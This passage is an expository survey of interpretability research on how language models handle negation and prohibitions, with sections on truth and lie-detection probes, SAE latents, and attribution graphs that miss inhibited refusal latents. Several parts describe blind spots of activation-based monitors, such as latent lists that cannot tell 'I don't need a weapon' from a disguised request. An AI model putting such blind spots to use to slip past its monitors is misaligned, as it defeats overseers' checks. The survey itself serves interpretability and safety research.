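They examined about 50 latents for each of about 20 prompts, but found readable latents that promoted the answer for only eight prompts, 13 latents in all. For the rest, either the latents made no sense or the effect was in the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. The words that these latents made less likely were mostly unreadable too.

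GPT-2 Small, an older model, also seems to handle negation partway through its layers. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) patched activations from affirmative sentences into negated ones. A few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 accounted for most of the effect.

Their failure rates are harder to use because they count a failure whenever "not" makes the target word less likely, even though a model should make "France" less likely after "Paris is not the capital of". By this standard, GPT-2 fails on every sentence about capitals. On a set of more natural sentences, removing the heads changed the average score only slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, and in the opposite direction to the main experiment.

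### What happens to "Madrid"

Yoon and colleagues did their main tracing on Gemma 3 12B, using only cases in which the model successfully changed its answer. Information about "not" takes a similar route to the one in Llama. It first reaches the words that define the kind of answer ("the capital of") and then moves to the end of the prompt. Patching the direct path from "not" to the final token had almost no effect.

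Negation shifts the residual stream at the final token in much the same direction regardless of the question. Yoon and colleagues call this direction the negation signal. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) finds that such directions are largely shared across languages. The signal doesn't specify a particular answer, such as "Paris". Subtracting it in one middle layer of Gemma 3 12B restored the model's answer to the un-negated question in 42% of cases, compared with 5% without the subtraction.

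The same operation had less effect in other models. It raised the rate from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5 9B and did not change it in Llama 3.1 8B. The layer used was not the most effective one for either model, but a later test with other layers restored the original answer in only 11% and 21% of cases. A single removable signal may be mostly specific to the Gemma models.

After the signal arrives, three things change in Gemma:

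- Some attention heads retrieve less of the original answer. One head in layer 31 gives 36% of its attention to words like "Spain" in the ordinary question and 9% in the negated one.
- Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the category of cities.
- A small set of MLP neurons promotes a favoured city, such as Paris. These neurons tend to favour the same candidates even when the original answer differs.

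That head's attention to "Spain" dropped sharply, but restoring what it had carried from those words moved the model's preference less than 1% of the way back to the original answer. Restoring what all heads carried from them across four layers moved it about 16%. Restoring 256 of the neurons moved it 25%, and adding the complete outputs of five selected heads brought this to 35%. Weakened retrieval therefore explains part of the shift, but most of it remains unexplained.

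It is unclear how far the neurons work by promoting alternatives such as "Paris". When Yoon and colleagues doubled the neurons' response to negation, the main effect was on original answers such as "Madrid", which became several thousand times less likely on average. The alternatives also became about three times less likely. This test can't settle whether the neurons lower the score of "Madrid", because a word's probability can also fall when other words' scores rise.

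### Failures and a training remedy

When the model wrongly repeats its answer, the same changes occur but are smaller. The layer-31 head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 38% to 17% in failures, compared with 9% in successes. Yoon and colleagues argue that the correction is too weak to overcome a well-supported answer, and models did repeat an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

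Their interventions support this more strongly for the neurons than for the heads. In cases where the model had always repeated its answer, removing what five heads carried from words like "Spain" lowered the repetition rate only to 95%, while doubling the neurons' response lowered it to 59%. They also found no sign in any of the four models that these heads supported the original answer more in the failed cases.

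Yoon and colleagues then designed a training method that enlarges the correction the model already makes for negation, especially when the original answer was more confident. Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 in the ordinary question, and 8 and 7 in the negated one. Negation has lowered the score for "Madrid" by 2 and raised the score for "Paris" by 1, but "Madrid" still scores higher.

The method multiplies these changes until another word leads by 4, the same margin "Madrid" originally had. A factor of 8/3 gives scores of 4.67 for "Madrid" and 8.67 for "Paris". The method then trains the model towards these scores, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

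After this training on one benchmark, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer on 97% of that benchmark's negated questions, up from 58%. On the other five benchmarks, the rate rose from 47% to 85%. The model's general ability hardly changed.

Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers did about as well on these rates, but the model learned to give nearly the same answer every time within a category. On the training benchmark, the most common answer in each category made up 92% of the total. Two methods that penalised the original answer more directly changed almost every answer on that benchmark, but about half of the new answers were the wrong kind of thing.

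The new method did not eliminate the bias towards favoured answers. When the original answer was also the model's usual alternative, the rate of changed answers rose only from 34% to 40%. For example, if a model usually answers negated questions about capitals with "Paris", it still has difficulty with "What is not the capital of France?"

### Orders not to say a word

Understanding that something is not Paris is a different task from obeying an instruction like "do not use the word Paris". In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) distinguish negation, which changes what has to be true, from prohibition, which restricts what the model may write. They found that probes could still detect a forbidden concept in the activations of models that had obeyed the prohibition. This is partly unsurprising, since the instruction usually names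 the concept, but the effect also appeared when the instruction only described it.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) traced how Qwen2.5 7B processes instructions not to use a particular word. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of its answers when the word was unlikely without the instruction, and in 44% when it was the obvious answer. In the last layer, attention made the word less likely, as expected if the instruction works by suppressing the word, while the MLP made it more likely.

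However, the MLP accounted for more of the difference between obeying and disobeying. For words that had been very likely, attention contributed −1.2 to the word's score when the model obeyed and −0.8 when it didn't, while the MLP contributed +9.7 when it obeyed and +12.4 when it didn't. Someone who looked only for components that lower the forbidden word's score would miss the larger change, which is the drop in the MLP's positive contribution.

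### Why the two main studies weigh suppression differently

Zhou and colleagues find that models process "not" mainly through construction. Yoon and colleagues describe a mechanism that relies heavily on suppression, but they also find that the model promotes a replacement, so the two accounts partly overlap. Part of the remaining difference comes from the prompts. "Not a gas" excludes a whole class and leaves solids and liquids, a natural grouping that a model could well have learned to represent. "Not the capital of Spain" excludes one city and leaves all the others, so there is little to construct beyond "some other city".

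Another difference is that Zhou and colleagues traced base models, while Yoon and colleagues traced models trained to follow instructions. Both studies include a version of Llama 3.1 8B, but removing the negation signal worked poorly in that model.

The difference in measures probably matters most, because the two studies mean different things by "suppression".

 

Suppose some heads add 5 to the score of "Madrid" in the ordinary question and only 1 in the negated one. Zhou and colleagues examine only the negated run and look for words whose scores the attention output lowers. They would not find "Madrid", because the heads still raise its score. Yoon and colleagues compare the two runs, so they would record a drop of 4 and call it suppression. The method of Zhou and colleagues would therefore tend to miss weakened retrieval, even when the weakening is large.

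To settle the matter, someone would have to run both kinds of prompt through the same model and apply both measures, on failures as well as successes. Two further tests would separate the accounts more directly:

- Keep the category fixed and vary what the prompt excludes, for example animals that are not amphibians, not mammals or not birds. If the model constructs a representation, the words that attention promotes should change with the excluded class. If it falls back on a favoured alternative, they should stay mostly the same.
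- Copy the middle-layer attention output from "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" into the neutral prompt "An animal is a". A constructed representation should make "frog" less likely there relative to "dog". Weakened retrieval should do little, since the neutral prompt retrieves no amphibians that could be reduced.

### What each process leaves to detect

If a model constructs a representation of what the negated phrase means, such as one that promotes "solid", even a positive-only SAE can in principle learn a latent for it. The label may still mislead, because a latent that promotes "Windows" would presumably look like a latent for Windows, with no indication that the prompt had excluded open-source systems.

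Weakened retrieval leaves no such representation. In the negated question about Spain, the layer-31 head gives 9% of its attention to words like "Spain", which looks unremarkable unless you know that it gives them 36% without the "not". A list of active latents from the negated run might show a weak latent for Madrid or none at all, and either result would also be normal for a prompt that had little to do with Madrid.

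The reference run for negation is easy to produce by deleting one word. It is much harder to work out which words to delete from a dangerous request to get a reference run in which the model refuses.

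## Can probes and features tell a negated statement from an affirmed one?

Researchers can see how negation changes a model's activations by comparing many pairs of sentences that differ only in the word "not" and averaging across the pairs to cancel out the subject matter. The change is easy to find, and an amplified copy of it can reverse the meaning of a sentence. But it reveals little about which part of the sentence the "not" applies to.

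### A direction for "not"

In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues used pairs of short sentences in English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They asked a model to translate each sentence and recorded the activation at the first token of the verb ("finish"). For each language, they subtracted the affirmative sentence's activation from the negated one's and averaged the differences over 150 pairs to get the negation direction.

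They then tested 100 new pairs with different verbs, adding or subtracting a multiple of this direction at every token of the source sentence while the model translated it. They counted a flip only if the translation changed polarity, stayed in the right language and otherwise kept its content. The table gives the range of success rates across the four languages and the language with the lowest rate in each case.

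| Model | Negation added | Lowest in | Negation removed | Lowest in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 65–87% | Vietnamese | 77–99% | English |
| Gemma 3 4B | 83–99% | Vietnamese | 88–98% | English |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84–99% | French | 95–100% | English |
| Qwen3 4B | 60–97% | French | 93–98% | English |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 95–99% | French | 93–98% | English |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86–95% | Vietnamese | 75–96% | Vietnamese |

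Random directions of the same length typically added no negations. They removed at most 8% of existing ones, apparently because damaging an activation can remove a "not".

A direction from one language also works in the others. The English direction added a negation in 48% to 100% of cases across the four languages and removed one in 77% to 99%. Directions from different languages had cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82.

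In the two larger Gemma models, one of the activation's thousands of numbers made up more than 80% of the direction's squared length and raised the average similarity between languages to about 0.96. Setting that number to zero lowered the average to about 0.65 but changed the flip rates by less than one percentage point on average. So two directions can look almost identical because of a number that barely affects the flip rates.

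Subtracting the direction can also reverse a negation that the output expresses without the word "not". It reversed the meaning in 30 of 44 cases where a model had translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word like "unwilling" or "dissatisfied". The Chinese sentences all contained an explicit negation, though, so this doesn't show that the direction also represents negative words like these in the input.

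The interventions were also much stronger than anything in an ordinary run. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the average difference by 2, 4 or 6 and applied it to every token, although they had measured it only at the verb. Like other steering results, theirs therefore don't show that the model relies on the direction at its usual strength. Simple classifiers could identify polarity perfectly from a wide range of middle layers, but steering worked best in a narrower range.

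### A single latent can do the same

An explicit negation adds a signal to the activations, so a positive-only SAE should be able to learn a latent for it. Nguyen and colleagues found one in each of the three models for which they had an SAE. They ranked latents by how much stronger they were on negated English sentences than on affirmative ones, and tested the top ten in each promising layer by adding or subtracting the latent's dictionary direction. Only a few of the latents gave strong control. These are the results for the best one in each model, on new sentences:

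| Latent | Negation added | Negation removed | Most often active in English on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 4 | 91–97% | 91–96% | "not" and "cannot" |
| Qwen3.5 9B, layer 10 | 93–99% | 94–98% | "not" and the full stop |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | 72–90% | 57–92% | the full stop |

The ranges cover the four languages. The latent did about as well as the full negation direction, except in Llama, where it did worst on Vietnamese.

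The three models' latents are active on different tokens. Gemma's was active on the negation word itself, "not" or "cannot", in all 150 English sentences used to find the direction. Llama's was active mainly on tokens after the negation, including the full stop in 83 of the 150 sentences and occasionally a negated word such as "read" or "easy". Qwen's was active on both the negation word and later tokens. None of the three was active on the full stop of an affirmative English sentence.

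The Gemma latent tracks negation less reliably in other languages, and a label such as "negation" would hide its false positives. In Chinese, it was active 41 times on a word meaning "very" in affirmative sentences, where a negation would otherwise go. In Vietnamese, it was active on the word for "I" equally often in negated and affirmative sentences.

Removing a negation also meant subtracting the latent's direction, often at tokens where the latent was already zero. A latent that can't go below zero can never have that effect by itself, so its activity on "not" is better evidence of what it detects than the removal rates are.

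### Why a truth probe can turn upside down

Probing for truth is harder than detecting the word "not", because the probe has to capture how the negation changes the claim. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that some early truth probes failed on statements containing "not". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that the failure persisted even when the training data included negated statements.

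Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested that a probe might be detecting "close association" instead of truth. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, so "The city of Paris is in France" is unsurprising as well as true. "The city of Paris is not in France" contains the same association but is false. In Llama 2 70B, the probability the model assigned to statements about cities correlated with their truth at 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones.

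*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) uses two directions to describe the problem. The general truth direction separates true statements from false ones in the same way whether or not they are negated. The polarity-dependent direction also separates them, but the true and false ends swap when the statements are negated.

Suppose the two directions are at right angles, and truth moves an activation by 1 along the general direction and by 2 along the polarity-dependent one. A true affirmative statement is at (1, 2) and a false one at (−1, −2). A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the combined direction (1, 2), because the two components always change together in its training data. A probe trained equally on both polarities learns (1, 0), because the polarity-dependent components cancel in the averages.

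| Statement | Activation | Trained on affirmatives | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained on affirmatives classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. In general, if truth moves the activation by *g* along the general direction and by *p* along the other direction, this probe's reading for a true negated statement is *g*² − *p*². The probe works on negated statements if *g* is larger, gives no information about them if the two are equal, and swaps true and false if *p* is larger.

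The polarity-dependent direction tracks whether a statement would be true with any "not" removed, and, despite its name, doesn't mark whether the statement contains "not". "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both fall at its positive end. This fits Marks and Tegmark's idea of close association quite well. A probe that relies on this direction scores the claim without accounting for the "not".

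*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found that in Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model, a direction from affirmative statements almost completely inverted true and false on negated ones. AUC is the chance that a random true statement gets a higher reading than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfect inversion. The affirmative direction scored 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

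The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. In the two-direction model this similarity is (*g*² − *p*²)/(*g*² + *p*²), so *p* would be about 1.6 times *g*, which is enough to invert a probe. Vicidomini also looked for the dominant direction in the differences between true and false statements of mixed polarity, without labeling which were negated. This method found the polarity-dependent direction, with a similarity of 0.959, and largely missed the general one. Looking for the largest contrast can therefore find a clear direction that is wrong for judging truth.

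The probe that Bürger and colleagues built combines a general truth direction with a polarity direction, which separates affirmative from negated statements. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fitting each direction on labeled statements, taking a reading along both, and training a small classifier on the two readings. Because the classifier only adds weighted readings, the polarity reading can move the threshold between true and false but cannot reverse the truth reading, so the probe still depends mainly on the general direction.

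### The inversion depends on the layer

Marks and Tegmark had already compared the directions that separate true from false statements about cities in Llama 2 13B, one for affirmed statements and one for negated ones. The two directions were opposite in early layers, later became roughly perpendicular, and finally lined up.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured this at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Probes trained on affirmative city statements were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, then recovered in the middle layers.

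At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one. Explained variation grows with the square of a length, so *p* was roughly twice *g* at layer 7, as in the table above, and equal to it at layer 12.

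Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage of the computation rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth. The algebra still holds, because it predicts both the inversion and the recovery if *g* and *p* can vary by layer.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed probes' failures on negated statements to the model being probed. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones for six topics, counting any AUC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B and succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B and all six in its instruction-tuned variant. Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

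That may be right, but they read each model at only one layer. For Llama 3.1 8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, so a mixed result is unsurprising. In a weaker model, the general direction could still come to dominate, but at a later layer. Separating capability from depth would require repeating the comparison at every layer of every model.

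Poulis and colleagues also found that asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the truth directions and can help probes generalise to other factual statements. A truth probe therefore needs testing at the same layer and with the same kind of prompt as in its intended use. Negation is also not the only condition that causes problems for probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many lie-detection probes fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs.

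### Concepts a model must not think about or mention

A prompt that forbids a concept usually names it, so checking whether the concept stays active while the model writes about something else is more informative than checking whether it is active on the prompt.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested this in 2025. They asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, or while *not* thinking about it. They compared the activations on the copied sentence with a vector for the word, taken from contexts in which the model was about to talk about it.

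In one example, Claude Opus 4.1, now an old model, represented aquariums strongly while copying a sentence when it was told to think about them. When it was told not to think about them, the representation was much weaker but still slightly above zero. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation of a word the model was told to think about fell to baseline by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on the output.

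So the model distinguished "think" from "don't think", and the prohibition greatly weakened the concept without erasing it. Anthropic's researchers suggest that some attention heads may copy information from earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately, which could explain the small remainder without any effort to monitor the forbidden word.

Ramnauth and Scassellati found a similar ordering with probes trained on Llama 3.1 8B, but more of the concept's signal remained under negation. They compared prompts that mentioned a concept, forbade it or left it out. At the last token, forbidding the concept raised the probe's score by up to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to prompts without it. The effect peaked in layer 3 and faded in deeper layers, but it stayed high when the model was free to mention the concept.

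The rise reached 0.63 when averaged over all tokens, but that average includes the forbidden word itself. Prompts that only described the concept avoid this problem. Their results are hard to interpret, however, because Ramnauth and Scassellati describe a peak within about the first four layers but also report that the strongest effect, 0.53, occurred in layer 32, the model's last.

Telling a model not to mention a word can make it more likely to output that word. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) gave nine open models instructions of the form "do not mention X", followed by distracting text of varying length. In most models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a very long distraction. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, which showed little or no effect.

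Mann and colleagues compare this rise in the forbidden word's probability to people who can't stop thinking of a white bear after being told not to. But naming a word tends to make a language model more likely to repeat it, and their neutral prompts left out the whole instruction, including the word. A prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it would show how much of the rise comes from the prohibition. When they disabled attention heads one at a time, they found that 27% of heads raised the forbidden word's probability and 30% lowered it. The heads that raised it most were in layers 12 to 17.

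None of these experiments measures SAE latents for the forbidden concept. A direct test would compare how strongly a "weapon" latent is active in "This is a weapon" and "This is not a weapon", and do the same for many other concepts. No such test seems to have been published. It would need a control, because Bolik and colleagues found that adding an adjective makes many of a noun's latents inactive. If the "weapon" latent became inactive after "not a", researchers would have to check that it stays active after "surely a" before attributing the change to the negation.

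Existing results make it likely that information about a negated concept usually remains in the activations, at least near the word for that concept. Even when a probe finds this information, the concept's own latent may not carry it. A probe can succeed by combining many weak signals, all of which might lie below a latent's threshold or belong to latents with other labels.

### Negation has to attach to something

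Suppose both latents do stay active, and a monitor lists "negation" and "weapon" for a user's message. The list would be the same for "I don't need a weapon" and "I need a weapon that doesn't look like one", although only the second message asks for a weapon.

This is known as a binding problem. A model has to represent which concept is negated, as well as the negation and the concepts themselves. A sum of feature directions can't do that. For example, if the activation at the end of a sentence were just the sum of the "negation", "weapon" and "radio" directions, it would be identical for "He brought a weapon but not a radio" and "He brought a radio but not a weapon". Zhou and colleagues likewise argue that simple addition can't explain how models understand negation.

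The steering experiments mostly avoid this problem. Each of Nguyen and colleagues' short sentences has one clause, so an added negation clearly applies to that clause. The interventions also mostly worked on 216 longer sentences from a translation benchmark, but the researchers first marked the tokens of the main clause and changed the activations only at those tokens. Their choice of tokens determined what the negation applied to.

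A list that shows where each latent is active could help. A language model reads from left to right, so it hasn't seen the next word when it processes "not". Gemma's latent, which is active on "not", therefore cannot indicate what the "not" applies to. Llama's latent is most often active at the full stop, after everything in the sentence that a negation could apply to. The best candidate would be a latent that is active on the negated word, but Llama's latent did this on only a handful of English words.

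Models clearly bind negation in simple cases, as when attention promoted "solid" for "not a gas". The late-layer truth probes are further evidence, because a model can't place "Paris is not in Australia" among the true statements without applying the "not" to the claim about Australia. But a truth probe gives only the resulting truth value, so its reading would be just as positive for the affirmed statement "Paris is in France".

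A latent for a specific combination, such as "no weapon", would distinguish that negation from the corresponding affirmation. A dictionary could hardly contain such a latent for everything a sentence might deny, so most cases would still depend on a general negation latent and its position.

Sentences with the same words in a different order would test whether such a latent binds negation to the word it negates. In both "The bag held not a radio but a weapon" and "The bag held not a weapon but a radio", "weapon" comes after "not". A latent that merely responds to an earlier "not" could be active on "weapon" in both sentences, while one that binds the negation should be active on it only in the second.

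## How can one feature's inhibition of another be traced?

To tell an inhibited latent from one that received little input, a researcher has to split the latent's pre-activation into the contributions of earlier components. Attribution graphs give this breakdown for one prompt at a time, but standard graphs omit every latent that inhibition has pushed to zero.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version of the method that Anthropic developed. It has five steps:

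1. Replace the MLPs. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents each read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.
2. Correct the errors. The imitation is imperfect. With the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model, the most likely next word matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed on the prompt, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret.
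3. Freeze the attention. They record how much each attention head attended to each token on this prompt and treat those numbers as constants. They do the same with the factors that rescale the residual stream.
4. Compute the edges. With those numbers fixed, an active latent affects a later latent's pre-activation only through addition and multiplication by constants. The weight of an edge is the source's strength times the overlap between the direction the source writes and the direction the target reads. If the two are at different tokens, the overlap includes the frozen attention between them.
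5. Prune the graph. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour.

A target's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges, if we ignore biases. Suppose a target latent stands for banks in the financial sense and has a threshold of 2. Two prompts both mention a customer who wants a loan from a bank, but the second says much more about a nearby river:

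| Source latent | Overlap with target | Strength, prompt 1 | Edge, prompt 1 | Strength, prompt 2 | Edge, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "loan" | 0.8 | 5 | +4 | 5 | +4 |
| "customer" | 0.5 | 2 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| "river" | −0.5 | 2 | −1 | 8 | −4 |
| Sum | | | 4 | | 1 |

On the first prompt, the target has an activation of 4, and the graph shows two positive edges and one negative edge. All the strengths are positive, so the negative edge gets its sign entirely from the overlap. A positive-only method can therefore represent inhibition between latents, as long as the target stays active.

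### A silent target disappears from the graph

On the second prompt, the target's pre-activation of 1 is below the threshold, so its strength is zero. The graph contains only active latents, so it leaves out the target and its three incoming edges, including the −4 edge that explains why the target is inactive.

The "river" latent may disappear from the graph too. Pruning keeps the nodes that influence the output along the graph's edges, and a latent that only silenced the target has no such influence. The graph therefore shows inhibition only when the target remains partly active.

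Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method assumes that "only active features are involved in the mechanism underlying a model's responses", but they point out that a response can depend on a latent being inactive. A researcher who already suspects a particular inactive latent can add it to the graph by hand. But there are tens of millions of latents, and the method is attractive mainly because it doesn't require a hypothesis in advance.

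Looking at the transcoder's weights instead of a single prompt doesn't easily solve the problem. The −0.5 weight between "river" and the target is there on every prompt, but so are vast numbers of weights that are only cross-talk. Filtering out the cross-talk by keeping only pairs of latents that are often active together would also discard the most effective inhibitors, because their targets are rarely active at the same time as they are.

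The original paper's restriction to active latents persists in later work. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making these graphs, computes the effects of each non-zero latent. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also builds its graphs from active latents and frozen attention. Swain and Dutta's suppression scores for refusal latents are one attempt to search the inactive ones.

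### The default "can't answer" response

The best-known example of inhibition between latents comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer questions by default and stops declining when it recognises what the question is about. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced this with a transcoder of 30 million latents.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku didn't recognise the name, apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. In the graph, latents related to sport promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" latents promoted the apology more strongly. The "can't answer" latents received positive edges from latents active on almost any chat prompt and from latents for unfamiliar names. The unfamiliar-name latents received input from the pieces of the name and from a general latent for first names.

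Nothing in this explanation represents a failure to recognise Batkin. Judging by the graph alone, Haiku might refuse any question that contains a name.

But when the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball". They computed a graph for the "can't answer" latents on this prompt and found that each was either inactive or weaker than before. Latents related to Michael Jordan activated latents for known entities and known answers, which had negative edges to the "can't answer" latents.

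Each prompt therefore shows a different half of the circuit. The refusal latents are active on the Batkin prompt, but their inhibitors are missing. The inhibitors are active on the Jordan prompt, where a standard graph would omit any refusal latent they had silenced. The unfamiliar-name latents also behave much like Hesse and colleagues' encoded absences, because any name activates them and recognition lowers their activation.

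Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing latents' strengths in the model:

- Raising the known-answer latents on the Batkin prompt inhibited the "can't answer" latents, and Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess.
- Lowering the known-answer latents on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".
- Raising the unfamiliar-name latents on the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal, contrary to what the circuit suggests.

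The changes in Haiku's answers are better evidence than the changes in other latents, because the intervention method guarantees that some of the latent changes will agree with the graph. But the interventions had to be much stronger than the latents' normal activity to have interesting effects. The researchers infer that they found only part of the mechanism, which seems right.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

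The same circuit may explain some invented answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it answered that it could not confidently name one.

On the Karpathy prompt, several of the known-answer and known-entity latents from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. They had inhibitory edges to the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" latents. When the researchers strongly inhibited the known-answer and known-entity latents, the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" latents became more active, and eventually Haiku refused. Haiku apparently recognised the name, and that was enough to suppress the refusal even though it didn't know the answer.

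This case is difficult for anyone who monitors active latents, because the warning latent is weak or inactive and the list instead contains a falsely reassuring latent labeled "known answer". It is also a single case study. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present only successes.

SAE work on other models supports the general idea. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs into known entities, about which Gemma 2 got at least two facts right, and unknown ones, about which it got every fact wrong. They looked for latents active almost exclusively on one group. The best latent for known entities was active on "LeBron James", for example, and the best one for unknown entities was active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown". Both latents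 worked across all four entity types.

Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activation itself, so these results show what the directions can do when the intervention is strong. In a gentler test, changing the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction sharply reduced refusals, which suggests that the model normally uses this direction when it refuses. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

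### What frozen attention hides

*Do I Know This Entity?* also reports a form of inhibition that a standard attribution graph cannot show. Some of Gemma's attention heads carry facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, and attend more to the names of known entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the name reduced this attention, even for a known entity, while adding the known-entity direction increased it. The unknown-entity latent can thus block the retrieval of facts by changing where later heads attend.

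Suppose a latent at the name contributes 10 to the answer's score for each unit of attention that a head gives the name. If the head's attention is 0.5, the edge from that latent to the answer has a weight of 5. If the unknown-entity latent reduces the attention to 0.1 on a second prompt, the weight is 1. The graph of the second prompt is computed with the attention fixed at 0.1, so it shows the weak edge but not the latent that weakened it.

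Ameisen and colleagues found prompts on which this makes their graphs "essentially useless". One was a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because its attention had carried information from the letter B in the list of options, but it didn't show how Haiku had chosen B over A and C.

Within months, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) offered a partial fix. It splits a head's attention score into one term for each pair of latents, one from each token. This is possible because the score multiplies information at the token that attends by information at the token it attends to. Each term either raises or lowers the score. With 100 active latents at each token, there are 10,000 pairs to consider.

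The researchers applied this to the question of whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they didn't. The term for the combination of "yellow" and "banana" was positive for the first group and negative for the second. Replacing "banana is yellow" with "banana is red" reversed the signs. When the researchers lowered a "yellow" latent and raised a "red" one in the input to these heads, Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

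However, a head distributes a fixed total of attention, so one token may receive little because another scored higher. The method calculates negative terms at every token, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the important ones, so someone has to look through them. The terms also cover only active latents.

Others have extended attention tracing to open models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs with attention nodes for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare contrasting examples to find which components of two tokens' activations produce high attention between them.

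In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trace signed contributions through attention and MLPs without training a transcoder. They note that an earlier method gave only unsigned scores, so suppression looked the same as promotion. Their test case was "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Alice". Part of the known mechanism in GPT-2 Small detects that "Bob" occurs twice and suppresses it.

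The method assigns each word credit for raising the score of a given name. The second mention of "Bob" lost its credit for that name, while the first kept it. This did not happen in control sentences with three different names. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. But the method passes credit backwards from the output through the parts that contributed to it, so inactive neurons receive none. It can show that a word was suppressed and yet miss a neuron that inhibition has silenced.

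### Heads that suppress copying

Researchers had found inhibition by attention heads before attribution graphs existed. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one head in GPT-2 Small that mainly stops the model from repeating words. For example, given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

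The researchers tested how much of the head's effect this mechanism explains by ablating everything else the head did. The mechanism alone accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found heads that systematically favoured the wrong answer, and copy suppression explains why a model would have them.

An attribution graph would represent this head poorly for two reasons. First, it treats the head's attention to "love" as fixed, so it would not show that the earlier prediction of "love" caused that attention. Second, it adds up all the paths between two nodes. If copying heads contribute +3 from the word "love" to its score as the next word, and this head contributes −2.5, the graph shows a single edge of +0.5, which hides two strong opposing effects. Breaking the edge down by head, as Kamath and colleagues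 do, can separate them.

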